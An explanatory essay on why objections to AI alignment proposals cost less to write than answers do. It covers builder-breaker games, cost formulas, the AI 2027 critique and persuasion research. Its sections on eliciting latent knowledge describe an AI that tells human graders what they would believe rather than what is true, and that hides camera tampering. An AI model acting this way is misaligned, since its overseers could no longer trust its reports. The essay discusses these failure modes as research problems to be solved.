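# The cost of raising and of answering objections in AI alignment debates

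## What the cost asymmetry is and where the idea comes from

An objection to a plan usually takes less time to write than a good answer does. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, a critic may need minutes to raise a doubt and the proposer hours to resolve it. The cost ratio is the time needed to answer an objection acceptably divided by the time needed to write it, so a ratio above one favours the critic.

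In a hypothetical example, a researcher proposes to keep an AI system honest by asking it questions whose answers human graders already know and rewarding it for correct replies. A commenter writes: "The model could learn to say what the graders would believe instead of what is true. Your training questions can't tell those two apart." To answer, the researcher has to explain how the two kinds of model would differ and check whether any training question would separate them. If none would, the researcher needs a reason to expect that training will produce the honest model anyway, which may require an experiment. Adding harder questions might help, but someone has to know the answers, and the proposal has to explain where those answers come from. The reply takes at least a page, and the commenter can then raise another objection in two lines.

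### Brandolini's law and the Gish gallop

The best-known statement of the idea is Brandolini's law. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a political talk show with Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister. The law is an adage, and the implied factor of ten isn't based on any measurement.

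There are two plausible reasons why refuting a claim would take more work than making it. Suggesting that something might be true takes less evidence than showing conclusively that it is false. There are also far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so it is easy to find a false claim that is hard to check. But exceptions are also easy to find. Mathematicians can quickly dismiss an obviously faulty proof of a famous unsolved problem, even though its author probably spent much longer on it. People also refute only the false claims that catch on. If those are harder to refute than the rest, people who refute them will overestimate how much more work refutation generally takes.

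Brandolini's law concerns a single claim, whereas a Gish gallop presents so many arguments, regardless of quality, that an opponent cannot answer them all in the time available. Eugenie Scott, the founding executive director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a US organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, named it after the creationist Duane Gish. Her *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes public debates between scientists and creationists. The creationist can say in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary scientist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was talking about the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a famous name does not settle a scientific question. In 45 minutes or an hour, the creationist can make a great many such statements,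 and Scott observed that even a scientist who deals with a handful of them leaves the audience thinking "Yeah, but..." about the others.

The Gish gallop depends on the format as well as the speaker. Scott was happy to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask what a claim implied. For formal debates, she recommended short turns on agreed topics, with ten minutes for a claim, five for the rebuttal and two for a follow-up. By her account, Gish's organisation, the Institute for Creation Research, refused to debate whenever anyone offered it those terms.

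Scott thought poorly of the arguments she was describing, but the mechanism does not require them to be false, because twenty sound objections would also use up a speaker's time. Her definition, which NCSE quoted from her 2023 Los Angeles Times column, is that the galloper pours out information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot possibly refute in the time available.

### Spreading and dropped arguments

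Competitive debaters use the same asymmetry as a strategy. "Spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", means talking extremely fast to raise more arguments than the other team can answer. It works because judges treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as conceded. Noticing a missing answer takes a judge less thought than deciding who won a difficult exchange. Spreading developed in policy debate, an American school and college format, and dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s. Its defenders say that speed leaves room for greater depth, while its opponents consider it exclusionary. In the early 2000s, organisers introduced a slower format, public forum debate, partly in response to spreading.

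In a debating round, both teams have the same amount of time and know before they start that an unanswered argument counts as conceded. Online disputes about alignment have no time limit and no judge, but readers may still take silence for a concession, even though the proposer never agreed to that rule.

### Alignment proposals and the builder-breaker rule

An alignment proposal is a plan or method for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It may be a precise training procedure or a paragraph describing a general approach. Researchers publish proposals in papers, reports and blog posts, and much of the argument over them happens in comment threads on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical alignment research. Threads stay open, so an objection can arrive an hour or three years after publication. Users of these sites know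 the imbalance between the effort of raising objections and the effort of answering them well, and one LessWrong post is titled *Repairing the effort asymmetry*.

Some alignment researchers also hold proposals to an unusually strict standard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes its method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes how it might fail. The problem it addresses resembles the invented example above. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture looks just as good. Since the system predicted that picture correctly, it must in some sense have taken the tampering into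 account, and Christiano and colleagues want to train it to report what it knows.

A round of the game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the system on questions that humans can answer with confidence, and hope that it will answer harder ones honestly too.
2. The breaker describes a test case, in which the system and the humans understand the world through different internal models.
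3. The builder describes the behaviour they hope for in that case, a "direct translator" that converts the system's own understanding into human terms.
4. The breaker describes something worse that the same training could produce, a "human simulator" that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, ask for more detail and look for inconsistencies.

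If the humans made no mistakes in their training answers, the translator and the simulator give the same answer to every training question, so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. The breaker wins this round, and the builder has to propose a new strategy. If the builder had shown that the scenario was implausible, the breaker would have looked for another.

A counterexample, in this setting, is a concrete, plausible situation in which a proposal fails. Christiano and colleagues rule out a strategy as soon as they find one, without asking how likely it is, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. They do this because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after systems pass that level, perhaps without clear warning or enough time to develop a replacement.

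The rule makes the two jobs unequal, however skilled or fair-minded the players are. The builder has to defend the claim that the method works in every plausible situation, while the breaker needs only one in which it fails. A breaker who wins a round eliminates the proposal, but a builder who wins a round eliminates only one counterexample and must wait for the next. No particular round completes the builder's task, because the goal is a strategy for which nobody can think of a counterexample despite trying hard.

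The same logic applies in mathematics, where one counterexample refutes a conjecture. But both sides can check a mathematical counterexample because it is an exact object, such as a particular graph. A counterexample to an alignment proposal is a story about a future AI system. Nobody can specify the story completely, and the system usually isn't available to test, so the two sides can keep disagreeing about whether the story is plausible. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods than about what it calls "conceptual alignment research". Most builder-breaker arguments are of the conceptual kind. In ordinary engineering, a designer can often answer an objection by showing that the failure would be rare and tolerable. The worst-case rule doesn't allow that answer, which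 is the main reason to expect a higher cost ratio here than in most fields.

Counterexamples also accumulate. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required every entry to handle all the counterexamples described so far. It listed nine features of a hard case, and an entry had to handle all nine together or show that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. If the organisers posted a further counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle that too. A critic can invoke such a list in one sentence, and each proposer has more to answer than the one before. However, the Center rewarded instructive failures by offering $5,000 for any strategy that only a new counterexample could break.

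*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker guards against accepting a bad plan, and the builder guards against missing a good one. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The essay treats a fiddly technical complaint as a good sign, because it suggests that the breaker found the outline plausible. The essay also allows for a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder claims only that failure is unlikely and can dismiss a far-fetched counterexample by stating the assumptions that make it improbable.

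One commenter on the essay objected that the method drives people away from promising ideas. When people hear that a system trained with simple rewards might learn to model and exploit the feedback process, they conclude that simple rewards will not work. According to the commenter, they could instead ask which training conditions would make that outcome likely, and experiments could resolve some of the uncertainty. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and suggested that the real problem might be a tendency to treat counterexamples as conclusive. The reply seems correct about the rules, but being allowed to answer does little for a builder who has no time to do so, and the tendency the author describes makes each unanswered counterexample more damaging.

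### Where the borrowed ideas fit badly

Brandolini was writing about false claims, and Scott about claims she considered nonsense, but many objections to alignment proposals are correct. The two-line comment in the invented example is close to the one that Christiano and colleagues raised against their own starting strategy and judged strong enough to abandon it. They then tried richer training data, including data from people helped by AI assistants, and again found counterexamples. Objections like these take a lot of work to answer because the proposal is flawed, so a high cost ratio is no reason to think an objection is bad. A proposer can also concede a correct objection in a sentence, and the work is then in repairing the proposal.

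The imbalance reverses when proposals are easy to write and hard to refute. The prize contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. Someone also had to read the other 141 and check whether a known counterexample already defeated each one. The organisers had warned entrants that they might not have time to respond to everyone. LessWrong's moderators have a similar difficulty with posts from new users. One moderator explained in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many of these posts arrive each day and the team has little time to evaluate each, so a newcomer should make the core point clear in about three sentences.

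Vagueness also makes more work for critics. A loosely described idea could become any of several training methods, and a breaker has to defeat them all to dismiss it. When the breaker has trouble doing so, Christiano and colleagues have the builder fill in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. In a comment thread, nobody can make a proposer be specific, and the proposer can answer every counterexample by saying that the critic has misunderstood the plan. Language models have made this worse. They can produce a post that looks like a careful proposal but contains only a couple of ideas, and a reader may have to study the whole post to find that out.

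## Estimating what it costs to object and to answer

In August 2025, LessWrong's head administrator estimated that answering a critical comment well enough for most readers takes about five times as long as writing it. The estimate appears in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, a post defending a three-year ban on one prolific commenter. The administrator called it a "best guess" and gave no data. The administrator has seen many such exchanges, but was also arguing that the commenter had placed unreasonable burdens on authors, and so may remember the exhausting threads best.

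Other people on LessWrong have suggested much larger figures, though for different comparisons. One commenter wrote that posts typically take 10 to 100 times as much effort as comments. This compares proposing with all commenting, rather than answering with objecting. The commenter's examples were posts that took tens of hours and comments that took less than a minute, which would put the factor above 1,000. The range was therefore probably an impression of typical cases. The person they were arguing with pointed to a comment of more than 3,000 words, which must have taken longer than many posts.

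The largest figure comes from an April Fools' post about how much more effort it takes to answer an objection than to raise one. Its writer describes making a claim as groundwork for a more interesting conversation, and a sceptic demanding several specific examples. The writer is sure that 20 hours and 10,000 words would clear up the misunderstanding, but doesn't want to spend them. If the demand took a minute to type, answering it would take 1,200 times as long. The case is deliberately extreme, but the pace it implies, 500 words an hour, is realistic for careful explanation. That pace leaves little time for research, so a proposer who didn't already know the answer would need longer.

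None of these figures came from timing anyone. A researcher could measure the ratio by asking critics and proposers to log their hours, but would also have to decide when an answer is acceptable, and readers disagree about that. Five is still the most useful figure because it is the only one meant to describe a typical answer to a typical objection.

### Where the time goes

In the earlier example, a researcher planned to train an AI system on questions with known answers, and a commenter replied that it could learn to say what the graders would believe. The researcher first has to work out whether the comment means that this outcome is possible, that it is likely, or that nothing in the training favours honesty over it, because each reading needs a different answer. In a seminar, the speaker can usually tell from someone's tone whether they are asking for help or politely pointing out a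 flaw. The head administrator thinks this is much harder online. A researcher who guesses wrong may spend an hour answering an objection the commenter didn't make.

The researcher next has to find the claim that the objection challenges. The objection threatens the whole plan if the training questions are the only thing meant to make the system honest, but the damage may be limited if the plan also includes a separate test for dishonesty. In an informal proposal, the claim may be unstated, and the researcher then has to reconstruct it before defending it.

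Checking varies most in how long it takes. The researcher may settle the matter by reading through the training questions, or may need to run an experiment that takes weeks. The researcher then has to write the answer. Other readers will judge it without the commenter's knowledge of the objection and without having done any of the earlier work, so the researcher has to explain the terms and head off likely misreadings.

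Finally, according to the head administrator, authors usually feel responsible for answering every criticism, but nobody blames a commenter who disappears without saying whether the answer was satisfactory. An author therefore may not know whether an exchange has ended.

A critic can skip most of these steps by phrasing a doubt as a question, or do them for the proposer by naming the claim, describing exactly how it fails and showing the calculation. An objection written the second way takes longer to write but less time to answer, so the ratio between the two times depends partly on who did the checking.

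### What forty objections cost

Suppose a proposal attracts 40 objections, each of which takes 10 minutes to write and 50 minutes to answer. Writing the objections takes the critics a combined 6 hours 40 minutes. Answering them takes the proposer 33 hours 20 minutes, which is most of a working week.

If 40 people wrote the objections, each spent only 10 minutes, and the proposer spends 200 times as long. A factor of five comes from answers taking longer to write than objections, and the larger factor of 40 comes from one proposer having to answer 40 critics. Even if answers were as quick to write as objections, the proposer would need nearly seven hours to write them all, even though no critic had acted unreasonably.

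This calculation assumes that every answer ends the discussion. If some answers draw new objections, the proposer's total time is:

T = N × c × k / (1 − r)

- T is the total time the proposer spends answering.
- N is the number of original objections.
- c is the average time needed to write one objection.
- k is the cost ratio, counting a single reply to a single objection.
- r is the average number of new objections that each reply draws.

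The formula adds up successive rounds. The proposer writes N replies in the first round, which draw N × r new objections. The replies to those draw N × r² more, and so on. When r is less than 1, the total number of replies, N × (1 + r + r² + …), equals N / (1 − r), and each reply takes c × k to write. The table shows the totals for the 40 objections.

| New objections per reply (r) | Replies needed | Critics' hours | Proposer's hours |
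|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 53 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 13 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 27 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 67 | 333 |

If each reply draws an average of 0.5 new objections (r = 0.5), the proposer's work doubles to 67 hours. At r = 1, each reply draws one new objection on average, so the work never ends, and above 1 each round is larger than the last. Follow-ups don't change the ratio of answering time to objecting time, because critics have to write them too, but they matter because the proposer has limited time.

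Since r has such a large effect, it can be worth writing a slower, more complete reply. If taking 25% longer over each answer cuts r from 0.5 to 0.25, the proposer finishes in 56 hours instead of 67. But a longer answer can also raise r, because it contains more claims for people to dispute.

The model assumes that r is constant and that follow-ups take as long to write and answer as the original objections. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. In the threads that led to the ban, the head administrator saw fewer people vote with each further reply. About three levels down, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users. A shrinking audience should produce fewer new objections, but the people who stay are the most likely to keep arguing. The model may also count some follow-ups twice. The guess of five was for a response that readers would broadly accept,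 and if producing one usually takes several exchanges, the five already includes some of them.

### When answering is cheaper

If someone has already answered an objection properly, the proposer only has to find the answer and link to it. If half of the 40 objections were repeats that took two minutes each to answer, the proposer's first round would take about 17 hours instead of 33. The ratio for the repeats would be 0.2, so the critics would have spent more time on them than the proposer.

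Answers can also be quick when an objection comes with a test that anyone can run. This happened in the dispute over AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a model of when AI companies would develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task their best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 is a forecast, not an alignment proposal, but the dispute is a good example because both sides described their work and mistakes unusually openly.

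Part of the model extends a trend in "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In one version, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

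A Reddit user showed the problem by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. Anyone with the published code could repeat the test, and a few lines of algebra explain the result.

The test made the objection quick to check, but agreeing on what the result meant took longer. The forecasters accepted the algebra but argued that the test changed only one of two linked numbers. In their view, the time a doubling takes depends on how capable AI systems already are, so anyone who assumes a far shorter starting time horizon should also assume a longer first doubling. They needed a section with its own graph to explain this.

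### titotal's critique of AI 2027

The nanosecond test became one item in a much longer critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published in June. It has roughly 12,000 words, nearly as many as the write-up it criticises, and about a dozen original graphs. A narrator reading it aloud takes 67 minutes to reach the conclusion.

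titotal did not say how many hours he spent. He worked in his spare time, and mentioned that he had been badgering the forecasters about one graph for a few weeks. He also read the simulation code, derived equations that the write-up had left out, and ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. Then he asked Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, to check the draft for factual errors. Even so, he had to retract one accusation after publication, because a parameter he had described as missing was in the write-up after all.

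Another reader, who looked at the same code more quickly, recounts in *The practical value of flawed models* that the accelerating curve seemed suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero. But that reader missed how strange the curve was, along with many of the other problems titotal found.

The forecast itself had taken longer still. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that work on the scenario began more than a year before publication and that three people eventually worked on it full time. He also thought the scenario should perhaps have included more strange events, but acknowledged that this "gives more ammo for critics", since any particular one is unlikely to happen. Specific claims help a careful critic, as the builder-breaker game showed, but they also give everyone more to object to.

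Lifland's first answer to titotal, written for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, was a comment of roughly 1,300 words, about a ninth the length of the critique. They admitted that a graph they had publicised did not closely represent their model. They dropped one argument for accelerating progress, agreed to clarify several passages, and awarded titotal $500 under a programme that paid people for finding errors. They rejected his main conclusions and said his criticisms would not significantly move their overall median date. The reply very probably took less time than the critique, which would put the cost ratio for this exchange below one.

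The reply took little effort partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't check everything. They said they hadn't dug deeply into titotal's section on how AI would speed up AI research, and probably wouldn't. In that section, titotal ran the model backwards and got the result that AI tools had slowed research in 2022. This was a symptom of what turned out to be the most important bug he found. Lifland later edited the comment to say that changes prompted by the critique might move the median significantly after all.

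The reply also drew new objections. One reader complained that the model's technical details looked like free parameters tuned to the forecasters' intuitions, and Lifland answered at length. titotal made a new argument against the accelerating curve, asking what could take an AI system, in about five weeks, from tasks needing a thousand years of human work to tasks needing ten thousand. For this one reply, r was at least 2.

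The full response, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came about six months after the critique. By a rough count, it is 15,000 words long with its notes, longer than the critique. The forecasters apologised for the delay and explained the bug. Their model used a multiplier for how much faster AI research goes with help from AI systems, rising from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The code calculated the halfway value as the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation only to the part above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The code therefore exaggerated the speed-up midway and predicted too early a date. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months.

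The forecasters also calculated the combined effect of all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller ones of their own. With Lifland's estimates, the median date in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They still rejected most of titotal's criticisms. They admitted that their reasoning about the accelerating curve was underdeveloped, but decided they should have given the curve more than its original 45% weight.

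Nobody published how many hours the full response took, so it is unclear whether the forecasters ended up spending more time than titotal. They had already answered his questions for weeks and checked his draft. Some of their later work was also useful beyond answering him. AI Futures Project used parts of the critique in building its next model, and well after the critique appeared, the team found another bug in the graph that titotal had questioned. Anyone estimating the time spent answering him would have to decide how much of that work to count.

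Unlike critics in most alignment disputes, titotal could run the forecasters' code and compare its output with published data. A critic of an untested training method often has nothing to run. Without code to run or data to check it against, the same effort might have produced a less decisive critique, and the answer might have been mostly argument.

### Who pays for careful criticism

titotal had originally been happy to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. He changed his mind because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. The $500 was a reward for finding mistakes, not payment for his time. If the critique took 50 hours, which is only a figure for illustration, he earned $10 an hour.

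A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who is sceptical of the danger from AI argues that careful outside criticism is scarce because of a "motivation gap". People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to spread the warning, prepare rebuttals and fund organisations. People who think the danger is small usually move on to something else. Similarly, Christians knock on doors to spread their beliefs because they think a great deal depends on it, but hardly any atheists care enough to do the same.

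Sceptics who do write therefore tend to have other motives, such as anger at a movement they consider harmful, political rivalry, personal dislike or the fun of mocking people. Those motives are enough to prompt a sarcastic comment but seldom weeks of work, and they often make the criticism hostile or careless. The writer estimated that AI safety received around half a billion dollars in funding, while almost no organisations worked on scepticism about existential risk from AI. The writer had earned nothing from publishing many sceptical articles and sometimes found the work unpleasant.

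If this is right, readers can't judge a position by the average quality of the attacks on it, since bad criticism would be common whether or not the position was correct. A motivation gap also doesn't show that the sceptics are right. People who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than those who doubted it, and they were correct. The gap can also close, as it did when climate policy threatened profits and became a partisan issue, which brought money and organisation to climate change denial.

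One commenter doubted that more motivation would make hostile critics careful. The commenter thought that the good work on both sides comes from people devoted to getting things right, and that many early advocates of reducing AI risk lost income and reputation by doing so. Another replied that motivation could be necessary without being sufficient. The reply seems right that even a careful person needs a reason to spend weeks on this question instead of another. The early advocates also fit the theory, since they thought the stakes were enormous.

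Motivation also affects how much work it takes to raise an objection compared with answering it. A critic with little reason to spend time will probably write a two-line objection and leave the proposer to work out what it means and check it. A critic willing to spend weeks can do much of that work first. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for this kind of effort, and joked that the way to get such critiques is to post the wrong answer at length. But AI 2027 had also attracted an enormous audience, which most alignment proposals never will.

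The gap should be smaller when one alignment researcher criticises another's proposal, because both usually think the problem matters. It is probably wider for objections to beliefs they share, such as the belief that advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The people most likely to reject such a belief have the least reason to study a proposal built on it. The forum writer warned against relying on insiders for these objections, because their jobs and friendships may depend on the movement, and because people find criticism more persuasive from someone who otherwise agrees with them. One remedy is to pay people regardless of their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute paid skilled forecasters to examine the existential risk from AI in depth and discuss it with people who were worried about it. The forecasters' estimates of the risk were much lower than the insiders'.

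## Deciding what an unanswered objection shows

A proposer who can't spare 33 hours will leave some of the 40 objections unanswered. Readers may assume that those objections have no answer, just as a debate judge treats a dropped argument as conceded. Psychologists have studied how people react to silence and to long lists of arguments, although none of the experiments described here tested alignment researchers. How people should react depends mostly on how often the proposer replies to objections that do have a good answer.

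### How people react to silence

Some of the closest experiments concern people accused of doing their jobs badly or dishonestly. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared three responses to an unproven accusation: apology, denial and "reticence", or refusing to say whether the accusation is true. In the first experiment, 102 graduate business students in the US watched a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter had heard that the applicant filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In some versions the alleged error was deliberate, to understate a client's income, and in others it came from not knowing the tax rules well enough. The reticent applicant said that the situation was complex and that the details should stay between her and her former firm.

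When she was accused of deliberate cheating, the students rated her integrity 4.41 on average if she denied it, 3.57 if she was reticent and 2.22 if she apologised. Denial beat reticence by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. When she was accused of incompetence, apology did best and beat reticence by 0.70 standard deviations. The results were weaker for the students' willingness to hire her or take a risk on her, and several of those differences could have been due to chance.

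The second experiment used 241 undergraduates in Singapore, who read about a chief executive accused of keeping shares he had promised to give up. Apologising for incompetence again beat reticence, by 0.88 standard deviations for perceived integrity and 0.67 for willingness to take a risk on him. Denying dishonesty had no reliable advantage over reticence this time, with differences of 0.26 and 0.01. The students' median rating of reticence as a legitimate response was 4.33 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint, but they still didn't trust the executive much when he was reticent.

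Ferrin and colleagues suggest that people believe an accusation as soon as they understand it and then need a reason to stop, which a refusal to comment doesn't give them. In a pilot study, the researchers measured trust just before and just after the accusation, without letting the applicant respond. An accusation of cheating reduced her perceived integrity from 4.93 to 2.93. When she refused to comment in the main experiment, she scored higher, at 3.57, so the refusal may have done no further harm. However, the pilot used a different group of students.

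An objection to an alignment proposal usually resembles an accusation of incompetence, since the critic is pointing out a mistake in the plan. These results suggest that a proposer who knows the objection is right should admit it rather than decline to comment. They are weaker evidence about a proposer who never replies, because the people who declined to comment in both experiments still gave a reason for not saying more.

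Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested what happens when nobody responds. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants, five about vaccination and one about action on climate change. Everyone heard or read an interview with a person who rejected the scientific evidence. In some groups, an advocate for science then corrected the facts, exposed the misleading rhetorical technique, or did both. In others, no advocate appeared. The interview did the most damage when there was no advocate. Compared with the groups that had one, attitudes were worse by 0.49 standard deviations and intentions to vaccinate or take action by 0.57. Either kind of rebuttal helped, and the experiments found no clear benefit from combining them.

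Even with an advocate present, the discussion usually left people less favourable to the scientific position than before. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, also found that misinformation kept a sizeable influence after correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. A proposer who answers an objection well may therefore not regain all the confidence lost because of it.

These experiments used claims that the researchers knew to be false, whereas an objection to a proposal may be correct, in which case readers ought to lose confidence in the proposal. The participants who saw no advocate also had no particular reason to think that anyone had declined to answer. The experiments therefore show how hearing only one side affects people, who may respond differently when they notice that an author hasn't replied.

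A proposer with little time might list objections without answering them. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, which combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more persuasive than messages that ignored them. Messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting them were the least persuasive, but people found them about as credible as messages that ignored opposing arguments. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) found the same order of persuasiveness across 17 messages.

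The penalty for listing unanswered objections is probably small. A review of 1,149 studies covered 30 choices about how to write a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side. For a typical choice, the average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were. Readers of an honest list also learn which problems the proposer knows about, and that may be worth more to them than a slightly more persuasive post.

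### Whether longer lists are more persuasive

In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory exam in the final year of university. Some students believed the exam might start soon enough to affect them, while others believed it was ten years away. Students who wouldn't have to take the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. Those who might have to take it agreed more after nine strong arguments but less after nine weak ones.

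If readers of alignment debates behave similarly, a list of 40 weak objections will impress people who skim the thread and put off those who study it. A proposer who answers only the best few may satisfy the careful readers, but the skimmers will still see a short reply to a long list.

Language models can quickly produce long lists of claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 different models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. If 62% of the objections on a critic's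 list were accurate, the proposer couldn't dismiss the list as mostly wrong and would have to check every item to find the inaccurate ones.

### How much silence should count

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an objection has no good answer. Suppose authors stay silent on 95% of unanswerable objections, and concede the other 5% or answer them badly. To judge what silence shows, the reader still needs to know how often authors reply when a good answer exists.

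If 100 of 200 such objections are answerable, a busy author who answers only 20% of those leaves 80 of them unanswered, along with 95 of the 100 that have no good answer. Of these 175 unanswered objections, 54% have no good answer, so the author's silence barely changes the reader's estimate from the initial 50%. An author who answers 90% of the answerable objections leaves only 10 of them unanswered, so 95 of the 105 unanswered objections, or 90%, have no good answer.

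The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

- P is the probability that the objection has no good answer, given that the author was silent.
- p is the reader's probability before noticing the silence.
- s is the share of unanswerable objections that meet silence, here 95%.
- a is the share of answerable objections that the author answers.

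| Answerable objections the author answers | P if the reader started at 50% | P if the reader started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 10% |
| 20% | 54% | 12% |
| 50% | 66% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% |

When an author never answers objections, an unanswered one gives readers no reason to think worse of its target. The probability in the table even falls slightly, because unanswerable objections occasionally get a reply and this one didn't. The reader's initial opinion of the objection also matters. If the objection looked weak at first, as in the right-hand column, silence from even a conscientious author leaves the reader at about even odds.

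Replies from a busy author are more informative than silences. The author who answers 20% of answerable objections replies to 25 of the 200, and only 5 of those 25 are unanswerable. A reply should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the objection is unanswerable from 50% to 20%, even before the reader judges the reply's quality.

Readers can't observe a directly. They can count how many objections got a reply, but that count includes the unanswerable ones. The author who answers 90% of answerable objections replies to only 95 of the 200, or 47.5%. An author who has replied to less than half of a thread may have answered nearly everything that had an answer, or may have run out of time and picked objections at random. To tell which happened, a reader has to judge some of the unanswered objections on their merits.

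It also matters which objections the author answered. Someone who replies to ten minor questions and ignores the most upvoted objection evidently had some time, so the silence counts for more than the overall reply rate would suggest. But answering that objection may require an experiment that takes weeks, while the minor questions took five minutes each. Readers should compare the silence with how the author usually handles objections that are as prominent and as hard to answer. They should also check when the objection appeared, since the author may never have seen a comment posted three years after publication.

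### When many weak objections matter

Objections that are each very unlikely to be right can still be risky to ignore when there are many of them. Suppose there are 40, each with an independent 2% chance of being fatal to the proposal. The probability that none is fatal is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one is fatal is about 55%. Answering eight of them completely and convincingly would only reduce that chance to about 48%.

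A critic who presents 40 weak objections may have a good case even if each one is probably wrong. This matters especially under the builder-breaker rule, where one successful counterexample eliminates a proposal.

The calculation depends heavily on whether the objections are independent. If all 40 restate one doubt in different words, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is fatal is still 2%. If they form eight independent groups of five restatements, it is 15%. Objections to the same proposal often overlap in this way. For example, many objections to training an AI system on questions that humans can answer express the same doubt about whether it will stay honest on questions they can't. Dependence can also raise the total chance. If at most one of the 40 could be fatal, perhaps because each assumes a different explanation of how the system works, their chances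 add up to 80%.

The 2% is also a guess. People are bad at telling a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by intuition, but with 40 independent objections, moving from 2% to 0.5% lowers the chance that at least one is fatal from 55% to 18%. So a critic can't establish that a proposal is probably doomed just by counting objections and giving each a small probability. Before dismissing the list, the proposer still has to read it to find out how many separate doubts it contains.

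### The tool AI exchange

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on making advanced AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between an "agent" AI, which carries out its plans, and a "tool" AI, which only shows its plans to people. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He regarded the institute's failure to discuss tool AI as a bad sign about its work.

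Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that many people thought they knew the obvious solution to AI safety but disagreed about what it was. Ray Kurzweil thought it was merging humans with AIs. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that valued a certain kind of complexity in what they perceived. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had each criticised the institute for overlooking a different answer. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on the risks and didn't mention tool AI. Yudkowsky granted that tool AI might be the right suggestion, but denied that failing to prioritise it showed negligence.

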